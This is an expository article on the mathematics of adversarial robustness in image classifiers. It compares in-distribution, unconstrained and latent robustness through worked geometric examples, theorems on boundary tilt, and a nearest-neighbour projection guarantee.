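# In-distribution and unconstrained adversarial robustness of classifiers

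## Classifiers, data distributions and the two measures of robustness

A classifier is a function that gives every possible input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns "ship" or "frog". Its adversarial robustness at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that changes its label. Researchers measure this in two ways. In-distribution robustness considers only changes that produce another input the data could contain, such as the same ship from a slightly different angle. Unconstrained robustness considers every change, including faint patterns of coloured noise that no camera would record.

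### Inputs, labels and perturbations

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier is a function f from R^m to {1, …, K}, where m is the number of dimensions and K is the number of classes. It divides the space into regions C_1, …, C_K, where C_i contains every point that f labels i. The regions do not overlap, and together they fill the space. Architecture and training matter here only through the regions they produce.

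The regions cover all of R^m, and most of R^m consists of meaningless inputs. A random point looks like television static. The classifier still labels it, although no training example shows what the label should be.

An adversarial example usually means an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the surge of interest in adversarial examples to pairs of images that people could not tell apart but classifiers labelled differently. The size of the change is usually measured with a norm, which assigns a length to the perturbation r, the difference between the new input and the old. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the input.

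*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, limits changes to CIFAR-10 images to 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The maximum-norm limit therefore lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that much produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. The Euclidean limit, however, lets an attacker change a single colour value by half its range. Because the two limits allow such different changes, a claim of robustness means little unless the norm is specified.

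### The support and the generator

Inputs in R^m come from a distribution μ, whose support is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) uses the standard definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every open set around it has positive probability. Much of the literature calls the support the "data manifold" and assumes that it has far fewer dimensions than R^m. Handwritten characters make this assumption plausible. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) points out that certain background pixels in the character dataset EMNIST always have the same value, so changing one of them produces an image with probability zero.

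Nobody can write down the support of the distribution of natural photographs, so Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces the data. A generator is a map g from latent vectors, which are lists of d numbers, to images. It produces an image g(z) from a latent vector z drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution in R^d, where each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In their experiments, g is a trained neural network and d is 100. The share of data in class i is the Gaussian probability of the set of latent vectors that g maps into C_i.

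A proof in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) shows that, for a continuous g, the support of the generated distribution consists of the image of the latent support together with its limit points. A Gaussian's support is all of R^d, so every possible output of g belongs to the support of the generated distribution. The same proof shows that this support is connected, which fits poorly with data whose classes are separate. Fawzi and colleagues allow for separate classes by letting g be discontinuous.

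### Three distances

Take an input x = g(z). Fawzi and colleagues define its in-distribution robustness as

r_in(x) = min ‖g(z + r) − x‖ over all latent changes r with f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x).

The formula adds r to the latent vector z but measures the distance between the two images. Because r can be anything, z + r ranges over all latent vectors. The formula therefore gives the distance from x to the nearest image that g can produce and that f labels differently.

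The unconstrained robustness drops the generator:

r_unc(x) = min ‖r‖ over all r in R^m with f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

Here r is a perturbation of the image itself and may point in any direction. Most work on adversarial examples is concerned with this quantity. Both formulas can use any norm, as long as it is the same one.

The third quantity, latent robustness, measures the change where it starts:

r_Z = min ‖r‖₂ over all latent changes r with f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(g(z)).

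The subscript 2 denotes the Euclidean norm. Fawzi and colleagues motivate this version by observing that latent vectors tend to encode meaningful features of a picture, such as its illumination, so r_Z measures how much such a feature must change before the label changes.

The unconstrained robustness never exceeds the in-distribution robustness. If a latent change r gives an image g(z + r) with a different label, then g(z + r) − x is a perturbation in R^m that changes the label. Every candidate in the minimum for r_in(x) is therefore also a candidate, with the same length, in the minimum for r_unc(x), so r_unc(x) ≤ r_in(x). This holds for any f, g and norm. Equality holds when the nearest point in the whole space with a different label lies on the support.

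Latent robustness does not fit into this chain because it measures distance in the latent space. If the generator is smooth, so that moving z by a distance t never moves the image by more than L · t, then r_in(x) ≤ L · r_Z. But r_Z can be much larger than r_in(x), because two images may lie close together while the latent vectors that produce them lie far apart.

### Data on a circle

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the setting with a one-dimensional latent space and a two-dimensional "image" space. Their generator, g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), wraps the number line around a circle of radius 1, making one turn for every unit of z. This circle is the support of the data distribution, but a classifier also assigns labels to the rest of the plane, where there is no data.

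Let f label a point blue if it lies above the horizontal axis and red otherwise. With the Euclidean norm, the three distances for some blue points are as follows.

| Latent value z | Point on the circle | r_unc | r_in | r_Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 1/8 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.125 |
| 1/100 | (0.998, 0.063) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.01 |

From the top of the circle, the nearest red point is the centre, which is at distance 1 and far from any data. If the perturbed point must lie on the circle, the nearest red points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at distance √2. Close to the colour boundary, the circle nearly coincides with the straight path down, so the two distances are almost equal.

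Two changes to the picture separate the measures further. If a small red patch is added just outside the circle, above the top point, r_unc at that point falls to the distance to the patch, while r_in and r_Z stay the same because neither depends on colours off the circle. If the patch is removed and the generator winds twice as fast, with 4πz in place of 2πz, each latent distance halves, while r_unc and r_in stay the same because the circle and the colours are as before. Latent robustness therefore depends partly on how the data are parametrised, and its numerical value means little without the generator.

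### Neighbouring notions

Leaderboards report robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the fraction of data points on which the classifier predicts the correct class under every perturbation in a chosen set, typically all those up to a fixed size ε. An input counts towards it when f labels the input correctly and r_unc is greater than ε. Bunzel (2026) compares 186 robust models in *VanillaBench*. The most robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. So about 18% of the images are labelled correctly when unaltered but have an r_unc of at most 8/255. For the images that withstand the attacks, robust accuracy does not show whether r_unc is 9/255 or 90/255. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so the leaderboard runs an ensemble of four attacks and counts the inputs on which all of them fail. This gives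 an upper bound on robust accuracy. Measured values of r_unc are also upper bounds, because a successful attack proves only that the true value is no larger than the perturbation it found.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) use "unconstrained" differently in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, where it describes attackers who do not have to stay close to an original image. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously agreed showed a bird or unanimously agreed showed a bicycle. An attack succeeded if the model confidently gave the wrong answer. In r_unc, "unconstrained" means only that the perturbation can point in any direction, and r_unc measures its length.

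*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing whether people notice such manipulations, later defined "unrestricted" adversarial examples in a way that again overlaps with in-distribution ones. The definition requires that people give the altered image the same label as the original, that the model misclassify it, and that human raters judge it hardly more modified than the original. It also requires that the transformation not be characterised by a norm bound on the pixels. It deliberately includes attacks that limit the change in a learned latent space, because these leave the pixels free. An attack that searches a generator's range can therefore count as "unrestricted", although r_in covers only such outputs.

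None of the three distances refers to the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what the new prediction f(x′) is compared with: the old prediction f(x) (prediction change), the true label of the original input (corrupted instance), or the true label of the altered input (error region). They place the work of Fawzi and colleagues under prediction change. Fawzi and colleagues note that this choice makes it possible to measure robustness on newly generated, unlabeled images. Only the error-region definition guarantees that the new prediction is wrong, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that it is usually impossible to measure, because perturbed points come without true labels.

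Because robustness is defined here by prediction change, a classifier that labels every input "frog" has infinite values for all three distances, even though it is useless. A small r_in is also not necessarily a defect. Where a handwritten 5 shades gradually into a 6, even a perfect classifier has to switch labels somewhere, so inputs near the switch have small r_in. Diochnos and colleagues show that a changed label and a wrong label are equivalent when the classifier labels the original input correctly and the true label stays constant within the reach of the perturbation. Both conditions are reasonable for tiny changes to clear photographs. The second is much less certain for r_in, since the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently may truly belong to another class.

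r_in differs from the on-manifold adversarial examples of Stutz and colleagues, despite the similar names. Their definition requires the classifier to misclassify the altered image while the original label remains the most probable one under the true data distribution, so changing a 5 into a clear 6 does not count. To meet this condition in practice, they train a separate generator for each class. Their attack encodes x as a latent vector and searches for a misclassified output while changing each latent coordinate by at most 0.3. They report the share of attacks that succeed within that cap. In contrast, r_in is a distance between images, with no cap on the latent change and no condition on the true label. Their cap is conceptually closer to r_Z, but uses the maximum norm instead of the Euclidean norm. Their results on how training affects on-manifold errors are therefore only indirect evidence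 about r_in.

### Belonging to the support and being likely

The support shows which inputs are possible, but not how often they occur. Suppose the generator on the circle winds more slowly, with g(z) = (cos z, sin z), so that z is the angle in radians. Under the Gaussian, values of z near 0 are the most likely, and the probability density at the leftmost point of the circle is about one seventieth of the density at the rightmost. If the generator winds at half that speed, the ratio falls to about one in 190 million. The support is still the whole circle, and r_in treats a jump to the leftmost point exactly like a jump to any other. Attacks that follow a generator also take no account of likelihood. Stutz and colleagues remark that with a perfect generator their search finds "hard" images regardless of how likely those images are.

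This hardly matters when the support is small and well-behaved, but it matters a great deal when the generator can produce almost anything. StyleGAN is an image generator whose best-known version was trained on human faces. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) searched for latent vectors that would make it reproduce given pictures, and found reasonably good ones for cats, dogs, paintings and cars, though human faces came out somewhat better. If the range of a face generator extends to cars, then "in-distribution" perturbations of a face include images that no collection of faces contains. Finding such latent vectors by search does not mean that random sampling would plausibly produce them. If a generator's range is all of R^m, r_in and r_unc are equal for every input.

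A generator's range can also miss part of the true support. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) reports that a StyleGAN trained on a smaller, high-quality collection reproduced the pose, background and lighting of face photographs but lost their other features. The paper conjectures that these faces lie outside the generator's range. The formula for r_in does not apply to such an input x, because no z satisfies g(z) = x. The value of r_in for real photographs therefore depends both on how much of the true support the generator's range misses and on how much the range includes outside that support.

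### From one measure to the other

Researchers continue to treat the two kinds of robustness as separate goals. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) builds on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times, takes the most frequent label and derives a radius within which that label provably does not change. The standard method adds noise equally in all directions, while the new one shapes the noise to match the variation among the input's 500 nearest neighbours in the training data. On detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, with the noise setting at 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with the shaped noise and 45% with the standard noise. The two figures certify different regions, because the same setting multiplies a different shape of noise in each method, so the higher figure does not mean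 that one classifier is more robust overall. The new certificate also covers only perturbations in the directions in which the neighbours vary.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) puts both kinds of robustness into one framework for two-class problems. It assigns each point of the data manifold an "escape energy", the smallest perturbation that carries the point to the decision boundary along some permitted path. With the classifier and the data held fixed, the two measures differ in which paths an adversary may use. The escape energy is r_unc if every path through the input space is permitted and a norm measures the perturbation, and something close to r_in if only paths along the manifold are permitted.

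Because r_unc ≤ r_in, a classifier that withstands all perturbations up to some size also withstands those that stay on the support. Bounding r_unc from below in terms of r_in is harder. In general, r_unc(x) can be arbitrarily small even when r_in(x) is large, as the red patch beside the circle suggests. But changing the labels off the support does not reduce accuracy on the data, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that a suitable change raises r_unc to at least half of r_in. This guarantee assumes access to the true support. In practice, the more pressing question is whether a similar guarantee holds when the support is replaced by a learned generator, a finite set of labelled examples or a rule for rejecting strange inputs.

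## Why robustness within the distribution does not by itself protect against other perturbations

A classifier with one straight boundary in the plane is enough to show that r_in places no lower limit on r_unc. Let the data lie on the horizontal axis, so that every input has the form (x1, 0), and let the classifier be

f(x) = sign(x1 + M · x2),

where M is a constant that sets the slope of the boundary and the two labels are plus and minus. On the axis x2 is zero, so the classifier reduces to sign(x1) whatever M is. A classifier with M = 0 and one with M = 1,000 give the same label to every input the distribution can produce, and no test on such inputs can tell them apart.

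Off the axis they differ. Take the point (a, 0) with a > 0. The other label begins at the origin for anyone who stays on the axis, so r_in = a. The boundary itself is the line x1 + M · x2 = 0, and its distance from (a, 0) is

r_unc = a / √(1 + M²).

For a = 1 and M = 10, r_in is 1 and r_unc is about 0.1. The shortest perturbation moves the input to roughly (0.99, −0.10), so nearly all of the movement is away from the data. As M grows, r_unc shrinks towards zero while r_in stays at a.

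One measure can even rise while the other falls. At (1, 0), the classifier sign(x1 + x2) has an r_in of 1 and an r_unc of 0.71. Replace it with sign(x1 + 1 + 20 · x2). The new boundary crosses the axis at −1, so r_in doubles to 2, but it runs at less than 3° to the axis, so r_unc drops to 0.10. Someone who tracked only r_in at this point would record an improvement, although arbitrary perturbations now need only a seventh of their former length. (The improvement is also local. At (−3, 0), r_in falls from 3 to 2.)

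The same calculation works for any linear classifier sign(w · x + b) whose data lie in a flat subspace P of R^m. Split the weight vector w into a part w_P that lies in P and a part w_⊥ at right angles to it. For an input in P the product w_⊥ · x is zero, so the labels of the data depend only on w_P and b, and at every such input

r_unc / r_in = ‖w_P‖ / ‖w‖.

The data constrain w_P. They do not constrain w_⊥ at all, and w_⊥ alone decides how far r_unc falls below r_in.

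### Tilting the boundary

This freedom is the basis of the account of adversarial examples in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). The accepted explanation at the time was that networks behave too linearly, so tiny changes to many pixels add up. Tanay and Griffin doubted that high dimension alone could explain adversarial examples. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide gap between two classes, to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then at 200 by 200. The classifier was no easier to fool with about fifty times as many pixels, because the perturbation that fooled it on 99% of test images grew from length 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side of the image.

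In their account, the angle of the boundary matters instead. If the data do not vary along some direction, the boundary can tilt towards that direction without changing any data point's label. In the plane example, this direction is vertical, the tilt θ satisfies tan θ = M, and r_unc = a · cos θ. When M = 10, the tilt is 84°.

Real data usually vary a little in most directions, but this small variation hardly changes the result. Tanay and Griffin analyze Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. By the cosine formula, the same tilt reduces the distance from a typical point to the boundary to about a sixth.

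They attribute the tilted boundary to overfitting. They trained the digit classifier at seven levels of regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. As the penalty weakened, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two digits rose from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. With the weakest penalties, the classifier relied on directions of low variance to fit its last few training images, and the perturbations that fooled it became faint and noise-like.

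Fitting noise explains tilt along directions of low variance, but not the plane example, where the variance off the plane is zero. Tanay and Griffin note that their classifier never tilted along directions of zero variance, because those directions contain no noise to fit. They also only hypothesize that their explanation extends to deep networks.

### The number of directions that leave the data

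The plane has one direction that leads off the data, whereas image spaces have thousands. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) focuses on the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the support. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, and *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates the dimension of the data at between 9 and 32, depending on the method. By these estimates, the codimension is more than 3,000.

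A classifier that withstands every perturbation up to size ε must be correct at every point within ε of the data distribution's support. These points form a tube that has the full dimension of the input space even when the support has a lower dimension, so a classifier can be correct everywhere on the support and still be wrong in much of the tube.

The formula for linear classifiers shows that small components of w along many directions that leave the support can together make r_unc much smaller than r_in. Suppose w_P has length 1 and w has a component of 0.1 along each such direction. With one direction, r_unc is 99.5% of r_in. With 3,000, w_⊥ has length 0.1 · √3000, or about 5.5, and r_unc is 18% of r_in.

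Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied only codimension by placing two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. Each circle was one class, with 1,000 training points. An ideal boundary would withstand any perturbation shorter than 1 in all of these spaces. Ordinary networks, retrained 20 times, became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose.

They also report that the perturbations point away from the data, but this is weaker evidence than the decline in robustness. In codimension 500, 93% of the perturbations lay within 10° of the directions perpendicular to the circle. However, a circle has only one tangent direction, so almost any random vector in 501 dimensions would do the same. In codimension 1 the figure was 88%, far above chance, but there the perpendicular direction also leads straight to the other circle, where the label ought to change.

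Experiments on full-sized image classifiers support the same conclusion. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many directions the resulting images spread over. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the generated images tended to spread over fewer directions when the network had higher robust accuracy.

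The figure of 3,060 dimensions describes how evenly the sampled images are spread. Strictly, for any network with continuous outputs, the set of inputs above a confidence threshold always has all 3,072 dimensions, because it contains a small ball around each of its points. The correlation across 18 networks also does not show that shrinking these regions would make a network robust.

### What training does with the free directions

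Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that training produces a tilted boundary in one simple setting. Their network has h hidden neurons. Neuron i computes w_i · x and replaces negative results with zero (the "ReLU"). The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons, and its sign gives the label. Gradient descent trains the vectors w_i, while the output weights keep their random starting signs. The data lie in a subspace P of R^m, which has ℓ fewer dimensions than R^m.

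The proof relies on the fact that each step of gradient descent changes w_i by a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in P, so the step does too, and the part of w_i perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value throughout training.

The first of two theorems is about the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves. If k of the h neurons are active at an input in P, the part of the gradient that points off the subspace has length at least √(kℓ / 2hm), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random initialization. This bound is about 0.5 when half the neurons are active and nearly all directions point off the subspace. A steep gradient suggests that a decision boundary is nearby but does not prove it.

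The second theorem proves it. A perturbation at right angles to P changes the label, and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (h/k′) · √(m/ℓ),

where N(x) is the network's output and k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current label. One fixed direction serves for every input, up to a reversal of sign when the label is the other one. When h/k′ and m/ℓ are moderate, the bound is a constant multiple of N(x). For training points near the boundary this output grows far more slowly than √m, the typical length of an input, so in high dimensions the perturbation is relatively tiny.

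The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(h − 1) · log(h²m), which permits at most eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments with larger networks support that view. They trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Dividing the first layer's initial values by a constant lengthened the perturbations needed off the subspace and those needed when any direction was allowed (r_unc), but barely changed those needed within the subspace (r_in). Penalizing large weights has a similar effect because it shrinks the untrained components at every step.

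Haldar and colleagues reply that these leftover weights matter only because training stops early. If training continues after the network classifies the data correctly, the weights within P keep growing while the leftover weights stay the same. The ratio of the leftover weights to the weights within P therefore goes to zero, and so does the tilt.

The reply is right about the limit, but gradient descent can approach it very slowly. In the plane example, gradient descent with the usual logistic loss leaves the weight on x2 unchanged while the weight on x1 grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving M therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove that a logarithmic rate also holds for a nonlinear network with two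 neurons, trained on two points at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps. Because the inputs are single numbers, the theorem covers the boundary's position between the two classes but not its tilt. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible but unproved.

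Haldar and colleagues offer a different explanation, which still holds when training has fully converged. In their model the data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Each cluster is a d-dimensional cloud in R^m, shifted in all m directions by a random offset that is the same for all its points. The offsets differ between clusters, so they help to separate the classes, and a fully trained two-layer network puts weight on them. Within a cluster this weight has a constant effect. But an attacker can change a point's offset, which never varies among ordinary points of the same cluster.

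Their theorem bounds the perturbations that suffice to change a label as ℓ = m − d grows with d fixed. In the maximum norm, the bound for perturbations off the support shrinks to zero if the offsets are as large as the assumptions allow. In the Euclidean norm, that bound levels off at about the same size as the bound for perturbations along the support, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a large Euclidean gap between r_in and r_unc. Even in the maximum norm, it proves only that r_unc becomes small. It gives no lower bound on r_in, and in their simulations the perturbation needed along the support also shrank in that norm.

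Their experiments change the number of input values while leaving the content alone. Adding a grey border to handwritten digits preserves all distances between images, yet networks trained on the bordered digits were easier to fool. A second test used photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated dimension of the data stayed near 30 while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, and the networks trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to perturbations measured in the maximum norm. Resolution made no difference for the enlarged 3s and 7s, which may be because that test used a regularised linear classifier. Such a classifier puts little weight on directions that carry no information, whereas a network starts with random weights in all of them. If so, extra dimensions do harm only when training leaves weight there.

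Slow convergence can also reduce robustness when the directions off the data are useful for classification. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers classes that overlap along the main directions of variation, so that only a low-variance feature separates them. For example, wing size varies a lot but doesn't fully separate birds from insects, since some insects have larger wings than a hummingbird, whereas the presence of a beak does. Gradient descent learns slowly along the low-variance direction, so in practice it stops at a boundary too close to the data, even though the fully converged boundary would be robust.

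These theorems all concern shallow networks and data whose support consists of flat pieces. Melamed and colleagues posed the case of a curved support as an open problem. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) found in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that the decision boundary tends to stay close to the data, with shallow dimples around examples of different classes.

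### Vulnerable points and the attacks that reach them

A small r_unc means that a short perturbation exists, but a given attack may still fail to find it. Huang, whose escape energy the previous section introduced, builds the theory around this distinction. One part covers which data points lie within a given perturbation of the boundary and how much of the data they make up. The other covers whether a specific attack can reach the boundary using what it observes of the model along its path through the surrounding space.

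The plane example shows both parts. If the data are spread evenly over the axis from −3 to 3 and perturbations can have length up to 0.1 in any direction, about 3% of the data are vulnerable when M = 0 and 33% when M = 10, although the labels on the axis are the same. An attack that follows the gradient immediately finds the short path off the axis to the decision boundary. An attack that searches only along the axis misses most of the vulnerable points when M = 10, so its failures would make the classifier look safer than it is.

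The division is different from the one between r_in and r_unc, which are both minimum distances and belong to the first part. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic, so it provides terms for describing the gap but does not predict how large the gap will be in a trained network.

### When the two measures agree

The gap between in-distribution and unconstrained robustness vanishes if the support of the data distribution fills the input space. At a single input, it vanishes if the support fills the neighbourhood out to the nearest point with a different label.

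A zero gap between r_in and r_unc does not guarantee that the classifier is robust. If we add vertical Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the data on the axis, the support becomes the entire plane, so the gap is zero by definition. The classifier has not changed, however, and with M = 10, r_unc at (1, 0) is still 0.1. The gap has closed because r_in has dropped from 1 to 0.1. The adversarial point at that distance now counts as in-distribution, even though it lies about 99 standard deviations from the axis and will practically never be sampled.

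Adversarial training fills the space more usefully by adding perturbed copies of the training inputs with their original labels. Haldar and colleagues suggest that it works because the enlarged data have no missing dimensions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers a related conjecture that such training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance. But the copies cover only small balls around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a fixed number of points, these balls fill a share of the tube around the data manifold that shrinks toward zero as the codimension grows.

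The measures can also agree on a thin support if the label does not change in directions that leave the support. In the plane this means M = 0. More generally, suppose the support is flat, or any other closed convex set, and every input has the same label as the nearest point of the support. Moving two points to their nearest points in a closed convex set never increases the Euclidean distance between them. So if a point has a different label from x, its nearest point on the support also has a different label from x and is no farther away, which gives r_unc = r_in.

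This argument fails on a curved support, where labelling each point by the nearest point of the support does not close the gap. In the circle example from the previous section, every point except the centre and those on the horizontal axis already has the same label as the circle around its nearest point. The label does not change along a radius outward from the circle, or inward until the centre. But r_unc at the top is still smaller than r_in, because an attacker can move through the inside of the circle.

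## The nearest-neighbour construction and its factor-of-two guarantee

Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives every point the label of the nearest point in the support, its unconstrained robustness r_unc is at least half its in-distribution robustness r_in. The result holds for a support of any shape and for any norm.

### The rebuilt classifier

They start from a classifier f and a generator g, and define a new classifier

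f̃(x) = f(g(z*)), where z* minimises ‖g(z) − x‖ over all latent vectors z.

The classifier f̃ labels an input by applying f to the closest image that g can produce, called the input's projection. The labels that f gives to points outside the range of g therefore don't affect f̃.

If x is an output of g, the smallest distance is zero, so the closest image is x and f̃(x) = f(x). The two classifiers therefore agree on everything the generator can produce. They have the same accuracy on generated data and the same r_in, because r_in depends only on labels within the range of g. The labels change only outside that range, which changes r_unc.

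In another example on the circle of radius 1, f labels points blue above height 0.5 and red below it. The nearest red point to the top of the circle is straight down, so r_unc there is 0.5. Along the circle, the colour changes 60° to either side of the top, so r_in is 1. Under f̃, each point of the plane takes the colour of the circle point in the same direction from the centre, so the blue region becomes a wedge with its tip at the centre. The point (0, 0.4) turns from red to blue, and r_unc at the top rises to sin 60°, or 0.87. The straight boundary of f is replaced by one with a corner, and Fawzi and colleagues remark that the construction can make a classifier more complicated in this way.

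The guarantee applies to a system that projects every input before labelling it, as the defences Defense-GAN and the more recent *PurSAMERE* (2026) do approximately. The construction does not change r_unc for the original classifier f.

### The proof

Let x be an output of g, and let x′ be any point of the input space that f̃ labels differently from x. Let p be the projection of x′.

1. The label f̃(x′) is f(p), and the label f̃(x) is f(x). They differ, so p is a point of the range that f labels differently from x. By the definition of r_in, ‖x − p‖ ≥ r_in(x).
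2. No output of g is closer to x′ than p is, and x is an output of g. So ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.
3. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − p‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ 2‖x − x′‖.

The first and third steps together give ‖x − x′‖ ≥ r_in(x)/2. This holds for every x′ with a different label, so for the classifier f̃

r_unc(x) ≥ r_in(x)/2.

A perturbation of length s can move the projection by at most 2s, and the label changes only if the projection moves by at least r_in. The argument works for any norm and does not require g to be smooth. It also does not depend on the number of dimensions, although extra dimensions made the ordinary networks in the previous section much less robust.

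The construction fully repairs that section's counterexample, the classifier sign(x1 + M · x2) in the plane with data on the horizontal axis. Euclidean projection onto that axis sets x2 to zero, so f̃ is sign(x1) for every M. With M = 10, r_unc at (1, 0) rises from about 0.1 to 1, the value of r_in at that point.

### When only half remains

The smallest example in which the factor of two is lost has a support of two points, at 0 and 2 on a line, with different labels. At each point r_in is 2. The nearest-neighbour rule switches labels at the midpoint, so r_unc is 1.

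No other way of labelling the line would serve both points better. Somewhere between 0 and 2 the label has to stop being that of the first point, and the further this happens from one point, the closer it is to the other. The same reasoning applies to any classifier and any two inputs x and y with different labels:

r_unc(x) + r_unc(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖.

If x and y are each other's nearest differently labelled points, at least one of them must therefore have an r_unc of no more than half its r_in. The factor of two is unavoidable for such pairs because their labels differ.

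The loss can be just as large when the support is connected. For example, suppose the support is the unit circle, coloured blue except for a tiny red arc at the bottom. The distance from the top of the circle to the nearest red point on it is almost 2. Under f̃, the red region of the plane is a thin wedge that starts at the centre and widens towards the arc. An attacker can reach this wedge by moving the input from the top to just past the centre, so r_unc at the top is 1.

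Here, unlike in the two-point example, the construction itself limits r_unc. A classifier that labelled only a small disc around the arc red would agree with f on the circle and have an r_unc of nearly 2 at the top, with little change to the robustness of the red points. If f already had that shape, applying the construction would halve r_unc at the top. The theorem gives a lower bound on r_unc, but it does not guarantee that f̃ is at least as robust as f. Fawzi and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for classifiers whose in-distribution robustness is much larger than their unconstrained robustness.

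Most inputs on the circle fall between these extremes. For the following table, the input is at the top of the circle, and the first column gives the angle between it and the nearest red point on the circle.

| Angle to the nearest red point | r_in | r_unc of f̃ | r_unc / r_in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
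| 180° (limit of a tiny arc) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the 90° row, the circle is split into halves, and we measure from the point farthest from both colour changes. From that row on, r_unc stays at 1 because the shortest path to a red point goes through the centre.

On a convex support, the construction loses no robustness, but only if the norm is Euclidean. *Modulus of supporting convexity and supporting smoothness* (2015) notes that, in any norm, projection onto a hyperplane at most doubles the distance between two points. *Metric Spaces with Linear Extensions Preserving Lipschitz Condition* gives 2 as the sharp constant for projection onto convex sets in the plane with the maximum norm.

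Under the nearest-neighbour construction, r_unc can be close to half of r_in even when the support is a straight line. Let the data be the points (t, t/10), labelled by the sign of t, and measure distances in the maximum norm. At (−1, −0.1), r_in is 1. Adding 0.55 to both coordinates gives (−0.45, 0.45), whose nearest data point is the origin, where the label changes, so r_unc is 0.55. The ratio r_unc/r_in approaches one half as the slope of the line approaches zero.

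### Supports with limited curvature

The table suggests that little is lost when r_in is small compared with the radius of the circle. For more general supports, the right substitute for the radius is the reach. *Curvature Measures* (Federer, 1959) defines the reach of a set as the largest τ such that every point closer than τ to the set has exactly one nearest point in it. The unit circle has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on it. A set of two points at distance 2 also has reach 1. A closed set has infinite reach exactly when it is convex.

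Federer proved, for the Euclidean norm, that if two points both lie within distance s of a set and s is less than τ, then their projections are at most τ/(τ − s) times as far apart as the points themselves. Apply this to an original input x on the support and a perturbed input at distance s from it. Since x is its own projection, the perturbation moves the projection by at most

τs / (τ − s).

A change of label requires a move of at least r_in. Solving for s gives

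r_unc ≥ τ · r_in / (τ + r_in).

This bound improves on r_in/2 exactly when r_in is smaller than the reach τ. If r_in is a tenth of τ, the unconstrained robustness is at least 91% of r_in.

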